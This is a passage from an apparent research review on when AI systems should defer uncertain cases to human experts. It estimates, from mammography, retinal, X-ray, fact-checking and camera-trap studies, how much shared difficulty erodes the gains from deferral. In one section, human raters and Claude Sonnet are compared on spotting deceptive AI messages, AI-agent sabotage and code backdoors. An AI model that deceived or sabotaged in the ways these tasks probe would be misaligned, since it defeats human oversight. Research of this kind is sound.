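The word puzzle results suggest that a model's size alone has little effect on how closely its performance tracks human difficulty. Between the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the score for finding valid words rose by 83%, but the correlation with human difficulty stayed between 0.28 and 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini found far more words and had correlations of 0.42 and 0.41. In the analogy experiment, by contrast, Llama 3.1 70B was the most accurate model but had the lowest correlations with people. The hints improved every model's accuracy but lowered the correlation for three of the four. Inani and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, since a model that is nearly always right shows little variation to compare with people's.

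The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a single set of right and wrong answers. Suppose people's error rates put a large set of questions in a strict order of difficulty, and a model fails on exactly the fraction e that is hardest for people. No model with that error rate could share human difficulty more completely. Yet the rank correlation between human difficulty and the model's errors is only

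√[3e(1 − e)]

The highest possible correlation is 0.87 for a model that fails on half the questions, 0.38 for one that fails on 5%, and 0.17 for one that fails on 1%. GPT-5 answered 94.6% of the medical questions correctly in Li and colleagues' test, so the correlation between its errors and the questions' difficulty for students could not have exceeded 0.39, even if it had failed only on the questions students found hardest.

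The correlation can therefore fall even as deferring to people becomes less effective. Suppose people are right on 80% of all questions but only 40% of the hardest 5%, and a model fails on exactly that 5%. People would correct only 40% of the model's errors, although a reader might infer from a correlation of 0.38 that people and the model mostly found different questions hard. Measuring human accuracy on each model's errors would show whether better models leave people with harder questions. Comparing correlations across models of different accuracy cannot show this.

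The data on shared errors are also older than the data on predicting difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the GPT-5 family, all from 2025, are the newest models whose errors these studies compare with people's. Xiong and colleagues tested models from 2026, but only on how well they predict difficulty.

### No accuracy figures for working experts

Most people in these studies were not the kind of expert who would receive deferred cases. The results for the medical questions come from students and licence candidates, not practising doctors. The Spelling Bee results come from people who play the puzzle. HUME's annotators worked in language technology but had no special training in most of its tasks, and El Assadi and colleagues expect experts would do better. METR recruited skilled people but measured difficulty by how long they took. Hardy's analysis includes agreement between human graders but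 no independent check on which grader was right.

Doctors and students might find different exam questions hard. Years of practice should help doctors with questions that include misleading symptoms, but they may have forgotten rare facts that students learned for the exam. If so, doctors would do worse than students on some questions that are easy for models and better on some that models get wrong. An exam also leaves out anything a doctor could learn from the patient.

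Experiments on fact-checking and safety judgements have asked people about items on which a model was unsure, but none of the exam and puzzle studies selected questions that way. A first test with doctors could use the 36 or so questions that GPT-5 missed out of the 667 medical questions. Researchers could mix these with questions it answered correctly, without telling the doctors which were which, and compare the doctors' accuracy on the two groups. With only about 36 errors the result would be imprecise, but it would directly measure whether doctors do worse on the questions the model missed, which the correlations do not settle.

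## Expert accuracy on the medical cases a model would refer

Hospital records contain decisions by working experts on large numbers of real cases, which the exam studies lacked. Researchers can use these records to test a deferral system that nobody ever used. They run a model on old cases, note which ones it would have passed to a doctor, and look up what the doctor decided at the time. Doctors read every case, so researchers can compare the doctors' accuracy on the cases the model would have passed on with their accuracy on the cases it would have kept.

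Studies of this kind tend to report how well the combined system performs, not how well the doctors do on the referred cases. The published figures for German breast screening are detailed enough to estimate both.

### A simulated referral system for German mammograms

Leibig and colleagues collected 1,193,197 mammography examinations of 453,104 women, carried out at eight German screening sites between 2007 and 2020. They trained their model on 70% of the women from six of the sites and used another 15% (the validation data) to choose the thresholds. They then tested the system on the remaining 15% and on data from the other two sites, which contained 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. Cancer is much rarer than that in real screening, so they weighted the examinations to restore the usual proportions.

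In the main version of the system, 97% of the cancers in the validation data scored above the lower threshold, and 98% of the normal examinations scored below the upper one. The model itself decided the scans that scored below the lower threshold or above the upper one. For the scans in between, the researchers used one radiologist's decision, recorded before discussion with colleagues. Two radiologists had read each scan independently, and the researchers averaged their results.

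| | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Single radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model with referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The combined system did better than a single radiologist, even though the model alone did worse. On the referred scans, the combined system uses the same radiologists' decisions as ordinary screening, so the improvement comes entirely from the scans that the model was confident about and classified itself. For a random cancer scan and a random normal scan from that group, the probability that the model gave the cancer the higher score was 0.982, compared with 0.951 for all scans.

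By the same logic, the improvement over the model alone comes entirely from the referred scans. Referring them to a radiologist raised the share of cancers found by 5.2 percentage points and the share of healthy women cleared by 3.0 points.

Vara, a Berlin company, funded the study and employed several of its authors. The evaluation code and data are public.

### Radiologists' accuracy on the referred scans

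Radiologists correctly cleared an estimated 89% of the healthy women whose scans the model referred, which is below their average of 93.4%. The model cleared 63.0% of all healthy women by itself and the combined system cleared 94.3%, so radiologists must have cleared the other 31.3%. If the upper threshold flagged 2% of healthy women, as it did in the validation data, then radiologists received the scans of 35% and cleared 31.3 out of every 35. The model alone would have cleared 28.3 out of every 35 of those women, or 81%.

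The surviving share, which is the real gain from deferral divided by the gain a planner would expect from the average, is then

(89.4 − 80.9) / (93.4 − 80.9) = 0.68

A planner who relied on the radiologists' average would expect deferral to prevent about 440 of the model's false alarms per 10,000 healthy women, but it prevented 300. The share of the expected reduction that deferral achieves depends on the assumed upper threshold, and would be 56% if the threshold flagged 1% of healthy women and 87% if it flagged 3%.

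Leibig and colleagues also tried other lower thresholds, and their results can be used to estimate radiologists' accuracy by model score. Raising the lower threshold moves another group of scans from the radiologists to the model, which clears them all. The increase in the share of healthy women cleared therefore comes entirely from false alarms that radiologists had raised in that group. In the table, 0% is the lowest model score among healthy women and 100% the highest.

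| Position of the scan among healthy women, by model score | Radiologists' false alarms |
|---|---|
| 44.5% to 53.1% | about 5% |
| 53.1% to 63.0% | about 6% |
| 63.0% to 73.8% | about 8% |
| 73.8% to about 98% | about 12% |

The more suspicious the model rated a healthy woman's scan, the more often radiologists also wrongly found it suspicious. The published percentages are given to only one decimal place, so each rate could be off by about a percentage point, but the upward trend is clear. Only the last row depends on the assumption that the upper threshold flagged 2%.

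The same method works for cancers with low scores. Moving the lower threshold from the 95% setting to the 99% setting returned about 4% of the cancers to radiologists, judging by the validation data. This raised the share of cancers found by 2.7 percentage points, so radiologists detected roughly two thirds of the returned cancers, compared with 87.2% of all cancers. Cancers that the model scored low were therefore also harder for radiologists to detect.

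Radiologists' accuracy on all referred cancers is less certain because it depends on how many cancers scored above the upper threshold. A share of 60% to 70% is plausible for this model, which found 84.6% of cancers with a much less strict threshold. Radiologists would then have found 73% to 81% of the referred cancers, and the surviving share would be 58% to 68%. Radiologists would have done as well on referred cancers as on all cancers only if about 41% of cancers had scored above the upper threshold.

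Shared difficulty probably reduced this system's benefit to about two-thirds of what average accuracy would suggest, for both healthy women and women with cancer. The system was still useful because the model's answers on the referred scans were much worse than the radiologists'.

### Certain and uncertain scans in the Netherlands

The hybrid system for Dutch mammograms sorts scans by a separate measure of uncertainty. According to RSNA, the probability that the model scored a scan with cancer above a normal one was 0.96 among scans classed as certain and 0.87 among those classed as uncertain. Cancer was about equally common in the two groups, at 9.8 and 8.6 cases per 1,000 examinations, so the measure picked out scans that were hard for the model, not just those likely to show cancer.

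On the scans where the model was certain, it found 85.4% of the cancers and double reading found 88.9%. The press release doesn't give these percentages for the uncertain scans, and its overall results don't show how well radiologists did on them. The hybrid system used the original double readings for the uncertain scans, so its detection rate would be close to that of ordinary screening even if radiologists had done badly on those scans.

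Two of the published examples, from women aged 67 and 63, show where deferral works best. In each, the model gave an invasive cancer a score too low for a recall, but with high uncertainty, and both radiologists had marked the scan for further tests. The examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common such cases are.

### Retinal photographs with several grades each

Several doctors must read the same case to show whether most doctors would get it right. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) used photographs of the back of the eye that many doctors had independently graded for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from high blood sugar that can cause blindness. The practical question was whether the patient needed to see a specialist. The reference label was an adjudicated grade, which several doctors had agreed on after discussing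 the image.

For each photograph, the human error rate was the share of doctors whose grade led to a different answer from the adjudicated grade. The model gives the same score every time, so the researchers measured its error rate over 2,000 rounds. In each round, they picked one doctor's grade at random for each photograph and counted how many patients would be referred based on those grades. They then had the model refer the same number of patients, starting with its highest scores. The model's error rate on a photograph was the share of rounds in which its answer differed from that of the adjudicated grade.

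The model's overall error rate was about 4%, compared with 5.5% for doctors, but doctors were less likely than the model to err on about 5% of the photographs. In a second set of photographs, which had no adjudicated grades, that share was around 10%.

Raghu and colleagues then simulated a system that gave some photographs to the model and the rest to doctors. To divide the photographs, they trained two small networks, one to predict where the model would err and the other where doctors would disagree. The best division reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. A simpler rule that used only the model's uncertainty also did better than either doctors or the model alone, but by a smaller margin.

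Part of this gain came from having more human grades per photograph, not from deferral itself. The researchers kept the total number of human grades fixed, so when the model took over some photographs, each of the others received more grades. A hospital that used the saved time to cut costs instead would gain less accuracy.

The figures also give a rough upper limit on the share of the expected gain that survived. The system could identify a group of photographs, 44% of the total, on which the model made no errors. All the model's errors were among the other 56%, where its error rate was about 7.1%. If doctors had kept their average error rate of 5.5% on those photographs, the overall error rate would have been 3.1%. But the best result for any division was about 3.5%, so the doctors' error rate on the 56% must have been at least about 6.3%, even with an average of 1.8 grades per photograph.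 At most about half of the expected gain therefore survived. This limit is sensitive to rounding, since an overall error rate of 3.3% instead of 3.5% would raise it to about three quarters.

Comparing only average accuracy could also mislead an administrator into replacing the doctors entirely, because the model made fewer errors than they did. That would give up the further reduction in the error rate from 4% to 3.5%.

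### Learning from past readings whom to trust

A hospital with past readings and outcomes can check whether the model or the clinicians were more accurate at each model score. CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow; Google DeepMind, 2023) learns from such records when to rely on the model and when to rely on the clinicians. For UK breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, without missing a larger share of cancers.

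A system that learns from past readings can account for scans that are hard for both the model and clinicians. If clinicians also did badly on scans with a certain score, the system could keep the model's answer, whereas a rule that uses only model confidence would still refer those scans. However, the 25% figure is for the whole system and does not measure clinicians' accuracy on the scans it referred to them. Google DeepMind also describes the medical setting as hypothetical.

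### Whether experts add information where models cannot

A doctor who is no more accurate than a model on a group of cases can still notice something the model misses. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) introduces a test for this. It looks for groups of patients that no available model can separate into sick and healthy, then checks whether a doctor's answers still distinguish the sick from the healthy within them.

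In mathematical terms, let X be the information a model receives, such as an X-ray, and Y the true diagnosis. A group S of patients is indistinguishable for a class of models if every model f in the class satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number. The covariance on the left measures how far a model's predictions rise and fall with the true diagnosis within the group. If it is near zero for every model but clearly different from zero for the doctor's answers, the doctor has information that the models do not provide. Alur and colleagues prove that predictions based on the doctor's answers can then have a lower squared error within the group than any of the models.

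They applied the test to 500 chest X-rays and eight leading models from a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority verdict of five radiologists served as the reference label, and three other radiologists represented human performance. Radiologists and models performed about equally well across all 500 X-rays. On 148 of them, all eight models predicted atelectasis, so their predictions could not distinguish between these patients, but the three radiologists' answers were still related to the reference label.

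This is evidence that the model and the radiologists find different cases hard, but it doesn't show that a hospital should have let the radiologists decide. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not, which gives the following counts.

| | False alarms corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Right answers out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | – | – | 106 |
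| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

Replacing the models' answers with a radiologist's would have produced one more correct answer with each of two radiologists and nine fewer with the third. When the first radiologist disagreed with the models, the radiologist was right 18 times out of 35, or about half the time.

The radiologist's opinion was still useful for judging risk. According to the reference label, 79% of patients the first radiologist considered positive had a collapsed lung, compared with 49% of those considered negative. A hospital could use this difference to decide whom to treat first or who needs another scan. Deferral makes poor use of the difference because it does not account for the fact that all eight models disagreed.

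These 148 patients differ from a typical deferred set because eight models agreed on them, so a rule based on confidence might well have left them all to the models. The radiologists, like the models, saw only the X-ray. Alur and colleagues therefore regard the result as a lower limit on what radiologists can add.

A doctor who has met the patient can use information that isn't in an image. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) compares patients with the same Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates risk in people with bleeding in the upper digestive tract. At most scores, including those just above and below the recommended threshold for hospital admission, physicians' decisions helped to predict which patients with that score would have an adverse event.

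The physicians must have used information that the Glasgow-Blatchford score leaves out, perhaps from talking to or examining the patient. But the score is a simple sum of points, and a modern model with the full medical record might pick up much of the same information. The result therefore doesn't show that physicians would add as much to other models as they add to this score.

### Images that radiologists can diagnose and models cannot

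The largest gap between doctors and models in this group of studies comes from a test of general-purpose chatbots. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models on 50 difficult cases. They had to name the single most specific diagnosis for each case from one image, without the patient's history. Exact answers earned one point and partly correct answers earned half a point. The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

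The gap is so large that radiologists would correct most of GPT-5's errors however much their own errors overlap with them. Ignoring partial credit, GPT-5 failed on 70% of the images and the radiologists on 17%. Even if GPT-5 also failed on every image the radiologists got wrong, they would have been right on 53 of every 70 images it failed on, or 76%. In the same worst case, trainees would have been right on only 21% of GPT-5's failures. These images were much harder for the model and for trainees than for qualified radiologists.

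The selection method favoured this result because it removed most of the cases that would have been hard for everyone. Radiologists and trainees from several institutions submitted cases, and two board-certified radiologists chose 50 of them. They included a case only if they had both come across it in practice or in an exam within the last five years. It also had to have one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone, without laboratory results or other kinds of scan.

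The cases a model defers in practice would not go through this filter. Some would be poor images or show early disease, and others would fit several diagnoses equally well. The radiologists' 83% is therefore weak evidence of how accurate they would be on cases that a hospital's model was unsure about. The experiment also doesn't show which images GPT-5 would have deferred, because the models were instructed not to express any uncertainty.

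Radiologists and GPT-5 both scored highest on MRI scans (98% and 45%) and lowest on CT scans (79% and 22%), with ordinary X-rays in between. This comparison covers only three types of image, and some of the published figures conflict. For instance, the trainees' scores for the three types average 56%, but their reported overall score is 45%.

All five models were available by August 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since, so the 30% does not measure how current models perform. If newer models can now diagnose the images that only experts could, the images they still miss may be harder for radiologists too. Datta and colleagues have kept the images private so that developers can't train models on them, and said they would test new models as they came out.

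### What records of past readings leave out

In retrospective studies, radiologists read scans without knowing that a model would have referred them. In a working system, they would know, and might look longer or become more suspicious. Experiments are needed to find out whether this knowledge makes them more or less accurate. Leibig and colleagues found that cancer was about as common among the referred scans as in screening overall, so radiologists would at least not have to adjust to a very different cancer rate.

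Their simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept everything the model decided. The researchers intended that, in practice, the model would fill in a normal report for the scans it cleared and show a warning only if the radiologist had not already found the scan suspicious. Radiologists could reject either suggestion, so they could correct some of the model's confident errors but could also overrule it when it was right.

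The reference labels are another problem because screening programmes usually take a biopsy only after a radiologist has become suspicious. If both radiologists miss a cancer, it is found later or not at all. Leibig and colleagues left out cancers that appeared between screening rounds, so in their data two radiologists together find 100% of cancers by definition.

Leaving out cancers that emerge between screening rounds can hide cases that are hard for both models and radiologists. Suppose a model misses 15 of 100 cancers that screening detected, and a radiologist finds 11 of those 15, or 73%. If the sample also includes ten cancers that emerged between rounds, roughly the proportion in the Dutch data, and both miss all ten, the radiologist finds only 11 of the model's 25 misses, or 44%.

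A model can also look worse than it is when it flags a tumour that both radiologists missed, because its correct answer either counts as a false alarm or is dropped from the data. To avoid counting such answers as false alarms, Leibig and colleagues required a clear follow-up for every normal scan. But this also excluded women who had dropped out of screening or reached the upper age limit, and their scans may differ from the rest.

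When a panel provides the reference label, radiologists or eye doctors are judged against the opinions of their own profession. If most radiologists make the same mistake on a certain kind of image, the panel will probably make it too, and a model that gives the right answer will be marked wrong. This makes doctors look more accurate relative to models than they are. Discussion among panel members, as in the study of retinal photographs, can correct careless mistakes but not a mistaken belief they all share.

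Noisy labels can change the results considerably. On Raghu and colleagues' second set of photographs, half of the doctors' grades served as the reference label for testing the other half. The model's error rate was about 10%, compared with 4% on the adjudicated set. The two sets contained different photographs, but the researchers attribute much of the gap to less reliable labels. As with mislabelled photographs of everyday objects, such labels will make models and experts appear to share more difficulties than they do.

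### What screening trials report

Prospective trials avoid some of these problems because radiologists work with the model's results on new patients. *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, summarises three such studies.

In MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, a model sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read each low-risk scan and two read each high-risk scan, while the comparison group had ordinary double reading. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the comparison group, and radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. The trial shows that a model can direct radiologists' attention without reducing the number of cancers detected. But it did not test full deferral, because a radiologist still read every scan.

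ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, compared several combinations of readers on the same women. One radiologist with a model found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the model alone found about as many as two radiologists. Two radiologists with the model found the most, so the model caught some cancers that both radiologists had missed.

The Hungarian study provides more direct evidence that some scans are hard for radiologists but not for a model. A model acted as an additional reader and flagged scans that two radiologists had not recalled. Rechecking these scans increased the number of detected cancers by 5% to 13%. In a retrospective study, many of these cancers would have been missing from the records or counted as normal scans. The result shows the model's value as a backup for radiologists, but it does not measure how well radiologists read scans on which a model is unsure.

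The results that Schiaffino and colleagues summarise describe whole screening strategies, not radiologists' accuracy at each level of model score. Accuracy by score would be hard to interpret in MASAI's AI group, because the score also determined how many radiologists read each scan. Two radiologists might find more of the cancers among high-risk scans simply because there were two of them.

The comparison group could provide a cleaner answer, because two radiologists read every scan in that group regardless of how a model would have scored it. Researchers could run the model on those scans afterwards, follow the women for several years to find the cancers that screening missed, and calculate the radiologists' accuracy at each model score. Schiaffino and colleagues noted in August 2025 that long-term outcomes from the trials had not yet appeared. They recommended that radiologists treat commercial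 AI tools as an optional aid whose findings they can overrule.

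## Experiments with people judging items a model is unsure about

In an experiment, researchers can have several people judge every item and can vary what those people know about the model, which most hospital records don't allow. But most participants are paid online raters rather than professionals.

### Fact-checking a chatbot's sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested deferral at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini's answers to users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. The reference label was the majority vote of three raters specially trained in fact-checking.

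The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web for evidence and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted answers, which left about 33 per sentence. They took the most common verdict as the model's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the model's confidence. This confidence could range from 50% to 100% and was fairly well calibrated.

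They also recruited 475 people online, who could search the web but saw none of the model's output. Each sentence received 5.5 human ratings on average, and the majority verdict counted as the human answer. The last column below follows from the other two.

| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 with model confidence of 62% or less | Other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 87.7% | 60.5% | about 92% |
| Human majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% | about 82% |

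The sentences that were hard for the model were also harder for people, but the difference in accuracy was about 11 percentage points for people and 32 for the model. When the researchers used the human votes for the 280 uncertain sentences and the model's answers for the rest, accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3%.

A planner who assumed that people would be right on 80.6% of the deferred sentences would have expected 90.6%. The surviving share, which is the real gain divided by that expected gain, is

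(71.3 − 60.5) / (80.6 − 60.5) = 0.54

Deferral therefore produced about 30 extra correct answers instead of 56, or about 54% of the expected gain. Human accuracy on 280 sentences has a margin of error of about five points, so even if the other figures were exact, that share could be anywhere from 27% to 80%. The paper's appendix also gives 84.7% instead of 80.6% for the same human majority vote, which would lower the share to 45%.

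The threshold of 62% probably makes deferral look better than it is. Jain and colleagues compared many thresholds, chose one of those with the highest combined accuracy, and reported the result on the same sentences. Such a threshold tends to pick out sentences on which people happened to do well and the model badly. The exact value is not critical, since deferral was better than the model alone over a range of thresholds below 74%. The best thresholds were similar in a later round of ratings, but that round used the same sentences and model answers, so a fair test would still need new sentences.

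Deferral also left most of the model's errors in place. The model got about 236 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of those were deferred to people. The model was fairly confident about the other 125, so people never saw them.

### Practice and effort

The figures above come from majority votes, and deferring to a single rater helps less. In a second round, individual raters without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 deferred sentences. They were right on 71.3% of the sentences the model got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Deferring to one such rater would correct about 68 of the model's errors but replace about 49 of its correct answers with wrong ones, for a net gain of about 20 correct answers.

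By the third round, the raters had practised on this task and on similar ones. A single unassisted rater was right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and on 74.1% of the deferred ones. The gap between all sentences and deferred ones hardly changed, going from about eight points to nearly nine, so practice made people a better fallback without making the difficulty any less shared. The surviving share for a single rater still rose, from about 47% to 61%, because people were further ahead of the model on both sets. The 47% is approximate because it combines figures from the first two rounds.

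Some of the shared difficulty may have come from raters' low effort. Jain and colleagues offered one group of raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Among the deferred sentences that the model got wrong, these raters were right on 67.1%, compared with 61.4% for raters without the bonus. They did no better on the deferred sentences that the model got right. Sentences that take a long web search to check could be hard for both the model and a hurried rater, and a bonus might lead the rater to search longer. The evidence is weak because the difference was barely statistically significant and the bonus did not clearly raise accuracy across all deferred sentences.

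Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old. A current model would probably make fewer errors on these sentences, and those it was still unsure about might be harder for people too.

### Human accuracy on the errors of newer models

Shi and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of tasks, all related to checking AI systems' behaviour. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets and recruited 416 online raters. Three people judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human committee's verdict.

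The committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The committees were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 76% of those it got right. On 12.7% of all items, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong. If their errors had been independent, this share would have been 21.7% (0.625 × 0.347). These figures correspond to an error consistency (κ) of about 0.39.

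Part of this overlap could come from mixing easy and hard datasets, as with the clear and noisy images in an earlier section. This can be checked with the published accuracies for the 3,163 test items, which were used to calculate the last column.

| Task | Sonnet | Human committee | Committee on Sonnet's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the chatbot reply a user preferred | 53% | 46% | 36% |
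| Reasoning puzzles | 49% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural knowledge | 73% | 71% | 40% |
| Facts that require a web search | 81% | 80% | 53% |
| Spotting deceptive messages from an AI | 47% | 47% | 28% |
| Deciding when groups need different treatment | 85% | 38% | 44% |
| Refusing unsafe tasks for a household robot | 78% | 85% | 46% |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 69% | 61% | 51% |

In seven of the eight datasets, the committees did worse on Sonnet's errors than on all items. The exception, a dataset about the different treatment of groups, had only 58 test items, and Sonnet got nine wrong. If errors had been independent within each dataset, the committees would have corrected Sonnet on about 20% of the test items, but they did so on 12%. Mixing the datasets therefore explains only a small part of the overlap between the committees' errors and Sonnet's, and most of it comes from particular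 items within each task.

Doubtful reference labels explain some of the rest. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be correct, so up to 10% could be wrong. One robot task, slicing a potato without guidance, is labelled "refuse", which they call debatable. In the dataset of preferred replies, the raters did not see the earlier conversation that the original user had in mind, so some items lack information that anyone would need to judge them.

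The datasets are not typical of the work a company might give a model. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%, because they wanted tasks that left room for improvement. They rejected datasets most often because the model already did too well. On one rejected test of finding hidden backdoors in code, the screening model scored 95.8%, so people could have corrected it on at most 4.2% of the items. The 12.7% is therefore partly a result of the selection. These data don't show whether people would correct a larger or smaller share of the rare errors on easier tasks.

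Despite this overlap, people complemented Sonnet better than another model did. The correlation between two judges in which items they got right was 0.41 for human–model pairs and 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. An oracle router, which always chooses the correct judge when either one is right, would score 79.1% with Sonnet and the human committees and 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini.

### Why confidence found few of the useful corrections

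Across all 3,957 items, choosing perfectly between Sonnet and the committees would have given 78.0% accuracy, nearly 13 points more than Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–model pairing. For each, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items. This favours the rules, but the average result was still 0.3 points below the better of the human and the model.

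This comparison is demanding because the better judge was sometimes the model and sometimes the committee. On the robot tasks, for instance, a rule had to be more accurate than people alone. A simple confidence threshold did improve slightly on Sonnet alone. It passed just under 10% of the items to the committees and raised accuracy over the whole test set by 0.7 points. That is about 22 more correct answers from roughly 300 deferred items, so the committees were only about seven points more accurate than Sonnet on the items where its confidence was lowest. The corresponding advantage in Jain and colleagues' experiment was 11 points.

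People did better than Sonnet on items it was unsure about in some tasks but not in others. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. Among the cultural knowledge questions in this group, there were 33 that only the human committee got right and 17 that only Sonnet got right. Among the reasoning puzzles, there were 11 that only the committee got right and 17 that only Sonnet did. This suggests that asking people is more useful when a model is unsure about local customs than when it is unsure about a puzzle, which people seem likely to find hard too.

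Many of the most useful human corrections involved one-sided mistakes that Sonnet made confidently. In one set of messages, an AI trading agent reported to its manager after receiving inside information. Sonnet wrongly judged 31 honest reports deceptive when the committee judged them correctly, and the committee made the opposite mistake on only two. On robot tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, the committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that they accepted. In 39 cases on unsafe robot tasks, a rule that compared levels of agreement kept Sonnet's wrong answer because Sonnet had given the same answer all five times.

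### Telling people that the model deferred

Jain and colleagues' first group of raters judged every sentence without knowing the model's confidence, so their lower accuracy on the 280 deferred sentences reflects the sentences alone. People who know the model was unsure might look more carefully or give up sooner.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of this knowledge with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to decide whether an animal was present. Wind and heat often trigger these cameras, so about seven in ten pictures are empty. The deferral rule passed 1,297 of about 150,000 test images to people. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

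In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 deferred images. They saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers assigned the images to these conditions at random, and chose the 80 so that the model was right on exactly half.

People were right 58.4% of the time with no message. Telling them that the model had deferred raised this to 61.9% on images of equal difficulty, a difference too large to be due to chance.

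The images had a far larger effect. Individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time on the more ordinary images used to set the deferral rule. Some of the fall to the participants' 58.4% comes from comparing different people, since the volunteers had chosen to work on the project and the participants were new to it. The researchers also chose the images so that the model was right on only half of them, which made the set slightly harder than a real deferred set. With the usual mix, the participants would have been right about 60% of the time, hardly better than the model's 57.7%. Anyone using the 96.1% figure to predict the gain from deferral would have greatly overestimated it.

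Among the deferred images, too, people and the model tended to fail on the same ones. When people weren't shown the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is about chance. In one published example, the animals on a plain are so far away that the researchers added circles to show where they are.

Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder when they knew the model had deferred, but they did not record how long each answer took. The model had deferred on every image in the experiment, but participants did not know this, so they may instead have assumed that images without the "the model deferred" message were easy and looked at them less carefully. In a working system, people would see only deferred items, so there would be no such contrast, and the benefit could be smaller or could fade. However,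 two experts who worked with the Serengeti images took the same test, and both did better when they saw the message.

### Other experiments in which a model delegates

*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared people delegating to an image classifier with the classifier delegating to people. The two main studies had 902 participants and used 100 ImageNet photographs. Participants assigned each photograph to one of ten categories, each shown with a name and 13 example pictures. When the classifier passed photographs to a person, the pair was more accurate than the classifier alone, even if the person was not very good at the task.

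That improvement is possible only if people were more accurate than the classifier on the photographs it passed to them. Any difficulty people shared with the classifier therefore didn't cancel the gain, but the improvement alone doesn't show how far their accuracy on these photographs fell below their own average. The example pictures probably helped, because someone who doesn't know a breed of dog can compare the photograph with 13 others. In the comparison with CLIP, a single example per breed greatly improved people's accuracy. Without the examples, people might have failed on more of the photographs that were hard for the classifier.

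When people instead decided which photographs to pass to the classifier, the pair did no better than the classifier alone. Participants were willing to use the classifier, and those who learned a sensible rule followed it, but they were poor judges of which photographs they would get right. The journal version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, reports the same difference between the two directions of delegation. Similarly, in Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's stated confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones better than agreement within the human committees did. A random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one 73% of the time for Sonnet, and higher agreement 64% of the time for the committees.

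According to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of research on human-agent teams, a 2023 experiment by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues found that people performed better and were more satisfied when a model delegated work to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. This is compatible with Bondi and colleagues' result, because a message can add a few points to a gain that exists without it. But people may have performed better because they received items that suited them, without judging any single item better than before. Bondi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by comparing answers to the same images with and without the message.

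### When people also see the model's answer

A deferral system could show people the model's uncertain answer along with the item. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, seeing the model's prediction made people less accurate. Their accuracy fell from 50.6% with no message to 41.9% with the prediction on images the model got wrong, but rose by 5.1 points, from about 66%, on those it got right.

Participants followed wrong predictions only slightly more readily than correct ones. On images the model got wrong, its prediction misled about 17% of the people who would otherwise have been right. On images it got right, its prediction corrected about 15% of those who would otherwise have been wrong. Wrong predictions reduced accuracy more than correct ones improved it, mainly because more people disagreed with the model when it was wrong, so there were more people to sway.

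A simple calculation shows why this is a problem for deferral in particular. Suppose that, on the deferred set, people alone have accuracy h and the model has accuracy m. Suppose also that anyone who would have disagreed with the model on a yes-or-no question adopts its answer with probability p, whether it is right or wrong. People then lose a fraction p of the items that only they had right, and gain a fraction p of the items that only the model had right. The difference between those two groups is m − h, so

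new human accuracy = h + p(m − h)

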